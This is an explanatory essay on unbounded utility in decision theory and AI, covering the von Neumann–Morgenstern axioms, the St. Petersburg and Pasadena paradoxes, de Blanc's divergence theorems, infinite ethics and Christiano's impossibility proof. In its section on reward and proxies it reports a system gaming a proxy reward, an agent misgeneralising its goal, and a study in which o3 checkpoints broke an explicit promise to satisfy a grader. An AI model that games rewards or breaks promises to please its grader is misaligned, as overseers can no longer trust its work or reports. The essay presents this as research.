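# Unbounded Utility and the Safety of Maximising Open-Ended Goods

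## What makes an objective unbounded

An objective is unbounded when there is no limit to how well an outcome can score on it. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it is unsure what will result. It matters for artificial intelligence because designers often give systems objectives of the form "the more of this, the better", and because several arguments about dangerous AI start from a system that always has a use for more. Those arguments tend to conflate four features, none of which implies the rest: a utility function with no upper limit, a utility function that rises linearly with resources, a rule of always choosing the maximum, and an objective that is only a proxy for what its designers want.

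The objective "make as many lives go well as possible" treats good lives as an open-ended good, meaning that more is always better and no amount is enough. An agent that has secured 10 good lives has a reason to seek an eleventh, and at 10^50, vastly more people than have ever lived, it still has a reason to seek one more. But the wording doesn't specify what the agent would risk to get more. Suppose that at each stage someone offers it a coin toss that either multiplies the lives by two and a half or wipes them all out. One agent might accept every time, another might refuse every time, and a third might accept at 10 and refuse at 10^50. All three could claim to be pursuing the stated objective, so distinguishing between them requires a way of scoring gambles.

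### Lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theorists call such a gamble a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. If utility equals the number of lives, the coin toss at 10 lives has an expected utility of 12.5, which is higher than the utility of 10 from declining the toss.

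Why choose by expected utility at all? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lays out its four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
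- Independence: mixing the same extra outcome, at the same probability, into two lotteries does not change their order.
- Continuity: given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as the middling one for certain.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, even if it does no calculation.

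Each condition has its critics. Completeness requires people to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty, and it is unclear that they must be able to. Independence conflicts with a common pattern of choice, the Allais paradox, in which people accept a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty. Transitivity has the strongest defence, because an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money.

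Continuity matters most here because it governs how enormous prizes trade off against small chances. Call the bad outcome A, the middling one B and the good one C. The axiom requires that there be a probability p at which a p chance of C, with A otherwise, is exactly as good as B. In utilities, p = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)). If A is no lives, B is 40 lives and C is 10^50 lives, and utility equals the number of lives, then p is 4 × 10^−49. A bigger prize lowers p further, but never to zero, so Continuity allows utility without an upper limit. It does exclude an outcome of infinite utility, such as the eternal life in Pascal's wager, because any chance of that above zero would be better than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), therefore treats infinite outcomes and finite but unbounded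 ones as two different problems.

Many people feel that no odds would persuade them to risk death for ten dollars. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives a starker example, in which the Continuity axiom implies that anyone who prefers green socks to red must accept some tiny loss in their chance of immortality to get the green pair. An agent that refuses any such loss has lexicographic preferences. It ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, by the most important consideration first, and looks at the next only to break exact ties. Under uncertainty, exact ties are rare because almost any act slightly shifts the chance of the supreme good, so sock colour would hardly ever affect the agent's choice. Still, Continuity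 may be more a convenience than a requirement of reason. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, finds the arguments for it much weaker than those for a strengthened form of Independence.

The theorem's guarantee is also limited to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that, within this limit, an agent can satisfy every axiom and have unbounded utility. The guarantee does not cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St. Petersburg lottery, a coin game with an infinite expected payout.

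### What the numbers measure

The axioms determine a utility function except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Doubling every utility therefore changes no choice, and an agent whose best outcome has a utility of a million is not for that reason more motivated than one whose best outcome has a utility of 1. But changing the unit or zero point can't give a utility function a ceiling or remove one.

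The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can change which choice has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

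Utilities encode which gambles an agent accepts, not how happy an outcome would make it or how hard it would work to get there. Language models illustrate the point about effort. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers, using a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025). The fitted functions predicted about 94% of choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a mock competition, on the promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. A plain exhortation to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The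 models apparently did not ignore the sponsor, since a harmful cause made their work worse than no cause at all. Their preferences were orderly and they could try harder, but their preferences did not drive their effort, at least on writing tasks with a hypothetical reward.

### The good, the resources and the utility

"Unbounded" can describe the amount of a good, the resources that produce it, or the utility an agent assigns to it. One of these can be unbounded while another is bounded. A collector who wants one copy of every stamp printed before 1900 wants a limited number of stamps, even with unlimited money. The number of good lives might have no limit while utility does, if each further life adds less utility and the total approaches a limit. Or physics might cap the number of lives while the utility function has no cap. If the physical cap were 10^50 lives, the agent's attainable utility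 would also have a maximum, but one so remote that the agent would behave below it as if there were none.

An agent's attitude to risking resources depends on both how its utility grows with the number of lives and how the number of lives grows with resources, so it can't be inferred from the utility function for lives alone. Suppose r units of resources yield x lives. If utility is log(1+x), each extra life adds less utility than the last. But if resources compound so that x = e^r − 1, utility equals r, which is linear in resources, and the agent will gamble with them at fair odds. If instead utility is linear in lives and x = log(1+r), the agent is cautious with resources but neutral about risk to lives.

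### Five shapes

Five formulas cover most of the possibilities. In the table, x is the number of units of the good (such as lives), the logarithm is natural, and k and t are both 50. The fifth and sixth columns concern a choice between a sure 40 units and a 50% chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise. The last column gives how likely 10^50 units would have to be, with nothing otherwise, for that gamble to be exactly as good as the sure 40.

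| Shape | Utility at 40 | Utility at 100 | Utility at 10,000 | Expected utility of the coin toss | Choice | Chance of 10^50 that matches a sure 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 40 | 100 | 10,000 | 50 | coin toss | 4 × 10^−49 |
| Logarithmic: log(1+x) | 3.71 | 4.62 | 9.21 | 2.31 | sure 40 | 3.2% |
| Saturating: 1 − e^(−x/k) | 0.551 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.432 | sure 40 | 55.1% |
| Capped: min(x, k) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 25 | sure 40 | 80% |
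| Single-peaked: −(x−t)² | −100 | −2,500 | −99,002,500 | −2,500 | sure 40 | none |

The linear agent takes the coin toss because it expects 50 units from it, and it would still do so if every quantity were multiplied by a billion. The logarithmic agent declines because its utility has diminishing returns. The first 40 units add 3.71 to its utility, and the next 60 add only 0.90. Daniel Bernoulli observed the same about money in 1738, noting that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 but a pauper cannot.

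A utility function with diminishing returns can still be unbounded. On the logarithmic curve, an agent can reach any utility M, however large, by obtaining e^M − 1 units. Utility grows very slowly, since 10^50 lives give a utility of about 115 and a utility of 1,000 takes about 10^434 lives. Even so, an agent with this function would stake 10^50 lives on any appreciably better than even chance of getting 10^100.

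The last column shows the effect of a real ceiling. With k at 50, the saturating agent needs at least a 55% chance of winning before it gives up its sure 40, however large the prize. A ceiling far above the stakes has little effect, because the curve is almost straight near the bottom. With k at 1,000, the saturating agent takes the original coin toss. It switches when k passes about 122, and the capped agent switches when its cap exceeds 80. The saturating curve, which economists associate with constant absolute risk aversion, never stops rising, so the good remains open-ended even though utility is bounded. Even at 10^50 lives, the saturating agent prefers one more if it can have it without giving anything up or taking a risk, and only the capped agent becomes indifferent.

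The single-peaked function replaces "more is better" with a squared penalty, which makes utility unbounded below instead of above. It looks the most modest of the five because it peaks at exactly 50 lives and never scores above zero. But an agent with this function might face a choice between no lives for certain, with a utility of −2,500, and a gamble that almost certainly yields exactly 50 lives but has one chance in 10^90 of yielding 10^50. The larger outcome has a utility of about −10^100, so that small chance lowers the gamble's expected utility by about 10^10, and the agent chooses no lives.

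### The function and the rule

These utility functions only rank outcomes and gambles, so an agent also needs a decision rule to turn the ranking into a choice. One such rule is "choose the maximum". Another might be "accept anything with an expected utility of at least 40". An agent that applied this second rule to the linear function could take either the sure 40 or the coin toss, and would have no reason to look further. An agent that maximises the single-peaked function, however, can keep rechecking its count long after it has its 50 units, for ever smaller gains in certainty. The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, requires both the open-ended good and the maximising rule.

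Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem blurs this distinction a little, because an observer can describe any agent that obeys the axioms as maximising some function. For example, an agent that cares only whether the count reaches 40 maximises a function that equals 1 from 40 upwards and 0 below. So when we say that an agent does not maximise, we mean that it does not maximise a particular function, usually the one its designers wrote down.

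### Reward, return and proxy

In AI, the function that designers write down is often a reward. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Limiting the reward at each step does not always limit the return. If each reward is at most 1 and the run never ends, the return can grow without limit when γ is 1, but it cannot exceed 100 when γ is 0.99.

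Reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. The proxy can differ from what they want when they also reward things they believe will lead to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix goals people hold for their own sake with goals they hold only as steps towards something else. A designer who wants lives to go well might add points for clinic visits, and a system that maximises the total can then score higher by arranging visits that help nobody.

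The trained system's own goal, if it has one, can differ from both. In one well-known case, an RL agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. The coin could be collected only once, so the reward had a clear limit, but the learned tendency to run right has no natural stopping point. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this process need not make the system want reward. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. A later note limits the argument to one family of training methods, model-free policy gradients.

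Training can nonetheless make a model more responsive to its grader, the automated process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when they had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader had therefore grown during training, which counts against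 the general claim that RL leaves models indifferent to reward. This does not show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the test cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

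## Infinite expectations and infinite worlds

Infinity can enter a decision in two ways. First, the sum that defines expected utility may grow without limit or never settle on a value, even if every outcome has finite utility. Second, the world may already contain an infinite amount of the good, so that nothing anyone does changes the total. Capping utility solves the first problem but does little about the second.

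### The St. Petersburg lottery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the standard version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2^n if the first heads comes on toss n. The player has a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the expected payout is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in money should therefore give up any fortune for one play, even though it has a 3/4 chance of winning $4 or less and only a 1/512 chance of winning $1,000 or more.

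The mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested two solutions in 1728. One was to cap utility, because he thought a sensible person would get no more use from twenty million coins than from ten million. If every prize above 2^24 dollars (about $17 million) counts as exactly 2^24, the first 24 outcomes add $1 each and the rest add $1 in total, so the lottery is worth $25. His other suggestion was diminishing returns, with utility equal to the square root of the winnings. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm in 1738. The expected utility is then the sum of n·log 2 / 2^n, which equals 2 log 2, or log 4, so a ticket is worth a sure $4 to someone who considers only the winnings.

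The logarithm works because it turns a prize of 2^n into a utility proportional to n, which grows far more slowly than the probabilities shrink. In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that faster-growing prizes bring the paradox back. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of prizes of 10^(2^n) dollars. In the table, utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize.

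| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize | Added to expected utility | Faster-growing prize | Added to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 0.151 | $10^2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 0.151 | $10^4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 0.113 | $10^8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | 0.003 | $10^1024 | 1 |

The same trick works against any unbounded utility function u. For every n, some prize has a utility of at least 2^n, because otherwise 2^n would be a ceiling. If the bank offers that prize with probability 1/2^n for each n, every possibility adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite. If u grows more slowly, the bank only has to offer bigger prizes. If utility has a ceiling M, no list of prizes can push the expected utility above M.

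The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee this, because Continuity excludes anything of infinite value. That follows only if the agent's preferences must cover the St. Petersburg lottery itself, not just lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

### Ties, and sums without a value

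Infinite expectations also make it hard to compare options. The Petrograd game gives one more unit of utility than the St. Petersburg lottery however the coin falls, so it is better, yet both have the same infinite expectation. Mark Colyvan proposes subtracting one game's utility from the other's for each possible result and taking the expected value of the differences. Every difference here is 1, so Petrograd is better by 1. The method fails if the games include St. Petersburg tickets as bonuses. Suppose one game adds a ticket if the first heads comes on toss two, and another adds one if it comes on toss three. The first game is more likely to give a ticket, but the differences include both plus infinity and minus infinity, which have no sum.

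The Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, has no expected utility, finite or infinite. If a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, the player gains 2^n/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2^n/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. But adding the same terms in another order, repeatedly taking one gain and then two losses, halves the total. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so a suitable order can produce any total.

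Nover and Hájek argue that the order of the tosses should not determine the game's value. In their story, the payoffs are written on a stack of cards, one for each toss, and someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, which does not change the game. Kenny Easwaran offers a better defence of 0.69, that the average payoff over many plays becomes ever likelier to be close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "weak expectation" as a modest extension of expected utility theory. The St. Petersburg lottery has no finite value even in this sense. Pasadena also depends on utility being unbounded in both directions, so a lower bound on utility would remove the Pasadena problem but not the St. Petersburg one.

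### De Blanc's theorems

No bank offers these games, and an agent might refuse to believe anyone who claims to. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved that this refusal doesn't solve the problem for one idealised kind of reasoner, because its ordinary uncertainty about the world already produces the same divergence. The best-known reasoner of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones more weight.

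In his earlier theorem, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, modelled the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc assumed the following:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
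- These probabilities need not be computable, but they stay above a computable floor. That is, some program can take any hypothesis's position in a list of programs and return a positive number no greater than its probability.
- Utility depends on the output, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some computable function without an upper limit.

Under these conditions the expected utility of trying k does not converge. The proof has three steps.

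1. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function F stayed above B everywhere, a programmer could write a program that finds its own position p in the list and outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as that output, which contradicts the assumption that F(p) is larger than B(p).
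2. Turn each program that finishes on k into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis repeats the known results for inputs already tried. For any other input, it searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number the program gave. The search always succeeds because utility has no limit, and the hypothesis fits all the evidence, so the agent must give it some probability.
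3. The conversion is mechanical, so the floor under the probabilities of the converted hypotheses is also computable. By the first step, their utilities outgrow the reciprocal of that floor infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore add a term of size 1 or more to the sum, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

The size of the number in a hypothesis can grow much faster than the hypothesis's probability falls. Suppose the probability halves for each bit needed to write the hypothesis down, at eight bits a character. Writing 10^(10^100) takes eleven characters, which divides the probability by about 3 × 10^26. Changing the 100 to 1000 adds one character, which divides the probability by another 256 but takes the number from about 10^100 digits to about 10^1000.

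Bounded functions always have convergent expectations, so under these assumptions a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The logarithm of the number of good lives is computable and unbounded, so its expected utilities fail to converge, as do those of the linear function. A reader's comment on Paul Christiano's 2022 essay *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a shorter argument for agents that also consider random environments. A short program can pick a utility level at random with St. Petersburg odds and then search through outcomes until it finds one that good. An agent that gives every program some weight therefore gives some weight to a Menger-style lottery.

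Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with utility a function of its whole infinite sequence of perceptions. As before, every computable environment has a probability above some positive, computable lower bound. Suppose some program can certify, for any given level, that a finite sequence of perceptions guarantees utility above it. Then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is instead unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined or minus infinity, and if both conditions hold, it is undefined. Experience does not solve the problem, because the environments that cause it agree with everything the agent has seen, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence with certainty.

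The environments in this proof pay out regardless of what the agent does, so their payoffs would cancel if the agent compared two policies by taking differences, as in Colyvan's method. But it is just as easy to write environments that pay out only if the agent's next action is to press a button, or only if it doesn't press it. Those payoffs don't cancel, so the differences need not converge either.

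De Blanc proposed several ways to keep expected utility finite, and thought a bounded utility function was perhaps the simplest. A reinforcement learner with capped rewards and a discount factor below 1 already has one. Restricting the agent to a smaller class of hypotheses can also work, but it rules out in advance some worlds that might be real. An uncomputable utility function can be unbounded and still have finite expectations. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, meaning the length of the shortest program that would generate them. This is hopeless as a goal, because no program can calculate it and it rewards patternless noise.

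De Blanc also suggested dropping the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He compared that assumption to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover an agent that values good lives whether or not it observes them. That doesn't guarantee that the agent's expected utilities are finite, and de Blanc thought his argument might extend to some agents of this kind.

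### The leverage penalty

All these results concern a mismatch between utilities and probabilities. Unbounded utility does no harm if enormous outcomes are improbable enough, so another approach is to change the probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of being able to decide the fate of N people should fall in proportion to 1/N, because very few of those N people can be in that position. Others have called this the leverage penalty. If the agent applies it on top of the usual complexity penalty, the 1/N cancels the N lives at stake, leaving only the complexity terms, which have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem no longer applies, because some of the penalised probabilities fall below any computable floor.

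The drawback is that the agent may be unable to learn. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pascal's Muggle*, a shabby stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars, and the listener gives this a probability below one in 10^(10^100). The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. Suppose this sight is 10^100 times likelier if the offer is genuine. Updating on it subtracts only 100 from the exponent of 10^100 in the odds against the offer, so the listener still dismisses it. The same reasoning would require rejecting a well-supported scientific theory if it implied that people today could affect enough lives.

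Christiano doubts the penalty for a different reason. In the discussion below *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, he argues that it penalises the wrong thing when utility depends on the whole universe, because it makes it unlikely that one person has unusual influence over a vast population but does not make the vast population itself unlikely. If a universe could contain unimaginably many people whose fate depends on one decision, it could also contain that many people in ordinary situations, making their own correlated decisions about what to eat. The stakes of an ordinary choice would then be just as enormous, with no special position to penalise. The critic he was answering was also unenthusiastic about multiplying in a factor of 1/N by hand, but offered a "wild guess" that a prior that properly accounted for the agent's place in the universe might make long St. Petersburg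 games less likely than their simplicity suggests.

### A world that is already infinite

So far every individual outcome has been finite. But some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets, as Toby Ord notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). If there are already infinitely many good lives, saving or ending a million lives leaves the total at infinity. If there is infinite misery too, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. An agent that ranks actions by the total good then has no reason to prefer one to another, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom called infinitarian paralysis.

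The expected number of good lives can be infinite even if the agent thinks the world is probably finite. With a 1% chance of infinitely many good lives and a 99% chance of a finite number, the expected total is infinite whatever the agent does. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, observe that this threatens the case for giving great weight to the far future, since the vastness that makes the future seem important might also make every option equally good.

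A bounded function of the total doesn't help here. On the saturating curve 1 − e^(−x/k), a world with infinitely many lives has a utility of 1 whether or not the agent saves a million people. The agent can still act if it thinks the world might be finite, because only the finite possibilities affect its choice. If it became sure that the world was infinite, it would be as paralysed as the linear agent.

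Comparing infinite populations the way mathematicians compare infinite sets can miss even large differences in how good two universes are. Suppose that 99% of the people on every planet are happy in one infinite universe and miserable in another. Both universes contain infinitely many happy people, and we can pair each happy person in one with a happy person in the other, with none left over. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that the universes are equally good.

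### Three ways to compare infinite totals

The overtaking criterion ranks one world above another if its running total of utility stays ahead from some point on. If the utilities in successive years are 1, 1, 1, … in one world and 2, 2, 2, … in another, the second world is better. The stream 1, 1, 1, … is likewise better than 0, 1, 1, …, so a single good year counts even in an endless future. But the criterion can't rank two streams if their running totals keep overtaking each other. For example, if the yearly differences between them are 1, −2, 3, −4, …, the running difference is 1, −1, 2, −2, …. The criterion also doesn't give worlds numerical values that could be multiplied by probabilities.

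Ord represents infinite values with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities that obey ordinary arithmetic. He assigns 1 + 1 + 1 + … the infinite number ω, so 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω and the stream with one empty year is ω − 1. The St. Petersburg lottery is worth about log₂ ω, which is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a 50% chance of a ticket is worth half as much.

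These numbers depend on a hidden arbitrary choice. Each hyperreal is defined by an endless sequence, such as a series of running totals, and two sequences count as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. The rule for which sets are large is called an ultrafilter, and no one can write one out in full. Depending on the ultrafilter chosen, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either a positive or a negative infinite number. Ord acknowledges that accepting only the verdicts that hold for every ultrafilter ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does.

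Order causes trouble for both methods. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by a year gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is also the result of taking one unit from every year. Any ranking that treats the loss as bad must therefore treat the delay as bad. The problem is worse for space than for time, because adding up value across space requires a starting point, and no point in space is physically privileged. More generally, economists have proved that any ranking of endless streams that counts every improvement and ignores the reordering of finitely many years either leaves some pairs unranked or relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without being able to construct it.

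Hyperreals work better for infinite worlds than for gambles with infinite expected value. An agent that valued a St. Petersburg ticket at log₂ ω should be indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed outcome worth that much, even though every prize the ticket could pay is finite and so worth less. Ord's best guess is that one should give up the principle this violates. Christiano thinks extended numbers only make consistent preferences over lotteries harder to find, and a defender of hyperreal utilities who replied to his essay agreed that hyperreals don't solve the St. Petersburg paradox.

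A lexicographic ordering might rank worlds first by average quality of life and then by the number of finite improvements. Saving a million people in an infinite world would then count if the averages were equal. But exact ties are rare, and even the slightest chance of changing the average would outweigh all finite improvements. Hyperreal values have the same problem, because any positive real probability of an infinite value ω, however small, is better than every finite good.

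*Infinite aggregation* (2021), Hayden Wilkinson's doctoral thesis, nonetheless argues that we need not abandon theories that add up value just because the universe might be infinite. The methods above support this limited claim. Paralysis comes from treating all infinite totals as the same number, and distinguishing between them removes it but leaves gaps or requires arbitrary choices.

### Goals that real numbers cannot express

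Some goals may call for a richer number system than the reals even when no world is infinite. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) imagines a robotic surgeon with an endless list of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly worse" always means a difference of at least some fixed positive amount r, real-valued rewards cannot represent this, because subtracting r repeatedly eventually gives a reward lower than the one for killing the patient.

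Designers could use a saturating scale, where the gaps between scores shrink, and score the procedures at −1/2, −3/4, −7/8 and so on, with death at −2. This still ranks the outcomes correctly, but the later procedures get almost identical scores, so small measurement errors would outweigh the differences between them.

A large finite number also cannot always stand in for an infinite one. Alexander describes a red button that pays 1 every time and a blue button that pays ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If the designer replaces ω with a million, the blue button looks better at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next blue payment is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would pay more than a million in that time. The agent therefore switches to red, which is wrong under the original rewards. The designer could make the payments grow with the waiting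 times, but that means working out the right answer by hand and writing it into the reward.

He proposes training agents on comparisons between actions instead of numerical rewards, or using other number systems. Of those he considers, he thinks the surreal numbers, which contain the hyperreals, are the most promising, though hardly practical. He also concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not produce artificial general intelligence, since a general intelligence could attempt tasks with such rewards. This does not follow, because a system can understand and attempt a task that its own training reward could not have expressed. Language models trained on ordinary numerical rewards already attempt proofs about the strength of mathematical theories, one of his examples. He is right on the narrower point that a real-valued reward builds in an assumption about which goods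 can outweigh which.

### Whether a finite universe settles the matter

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg lottery because no bank could pay every possible prize. If the largest possible payout is 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, a ticket is worth only $41 to an agent with linear utility, and doubling that limit adds $1. Physics may impose a similar limit on lives. A comment below Christiano's essay suggests multiplying the maximum density of information by the volume of space and time that anyone can affect before the universe runs down. If the result is finite, so are the number of possible outcomes and every expected utility.

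That conclusion requires certainty about the limit. Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the bank can always pay gives the ticket an infinite expected value. Being certain that some limit exists is not enough either. Suppose that, for each positive whole number n, an agent gives a 1/2^n chance to the hypothesis that the universe can support at most 2^n × 10^50 good lives. The agent is certain that the maximum is finite, but its expected value is infinite because each hypothesis adds 10^50 to it.

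Ordinary assumptions can produce this kind of uncertainty. Ord points out that the expected length of the future can be infinite even if humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, provided no one knows how low the risk is. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1%. Risks between 0.1% and 1% add about 230 years to the expected length, as do risks between 0.01% and 0.1%, and so on for each band ten times smaller, so the total is infinite. Christiano likewise thinks that, given his actual beliefs, the expected number of happy people diverges in the way the expected payoff of the St. Petersburg lottery does.

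Even finite resources might yield an infinite amount of a good. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could get infinitely many years of experience from a finite amount of energy by alternating fixed periods of activity with ever longer periods of hibernation.

In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on the value of gambles that supposedly have no expectation. He assumes that only a limited amount of utility can accrue in a fixed time, and gives some positive probability to a common limit on the expected utility of all possible gambles. He combines these assumptions with standard principles of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one finds oneself in a certain situation. Anyone who rejects his assumptions about limited utility cannot rely on this result.

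A physical limit also differs from a ceiling in the utility function because agents would respond differently to new evidence. If physicists raised their estimate of the maximum from 10^50 lives to 10^60, an agent with linear utility would want the extra lives and accept new risks to get them, while an agent whose utility was capped at 10^50 lives would not.

Even if the universe contains infinitely many lives, two actions may differ in their effects on only finitely many of them, because light and matter can travel only so far. An agent that compares those differences, as the overtaking criterion in effect does, gets a finite answer that doesn't depend on the order in which the lives are added up. Christiano's correlated decisions are an exception. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many near-copies of the agent who choose as it does, and if the agent counts their choices as consequences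 of its own, the difference between two actions becomes infinite.

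## Whether unbounded preferences can be consistent

When an expectation is infinite or undefined, the expected-utility formula breaks down. Paul Christiano's 2022 essay on unbounded utilities proves that an agent cannot always solve this by dropping the formula and simply preferring some lotteries to others. If the agent's preferences must cover all lotteries, they cannot meet three conditions that each look modest. The proof uses no numerical utilities, and it allows preferences that are not transitive or that leave some pairs of lotteries unranked.

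### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano's three conditions are:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: starting from some baseline outcome, there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that the agent prefers an even chance of the next outcome, with the baseline otherwise, to having the current outcome for certain.
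- Dominance: take two lists of lotteries, and suppose the agent prefers each lottery on the second list to its counterpart on the first. Then it prefers a mixture of the second list to a mixture of the first with the same probabilities. The lists may be endless.

For an agent whose utility is linear in lives, the baseline could be 0 lives and the series could be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Let L be the lottery in the first two columns of this table, whose rows continue forever.

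| Chance | Outcome in L | Replacement the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 lives | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 life | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 lives | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 lives | even chance of 0 or 27 |

The contradiction takes three steps.

1. The agent prefers the replacement in every row, so by Dominance it prefers the lottery made up of all the replacements to L.
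2. In that new lottery, the chance of 0 lives is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. The chance of 1 life is half of 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of 3 lives is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the table. These are exactly the chances in L, so the new lottery is L.
3. The agent therefore prefers L to itself, which Antisymmetry forbids.

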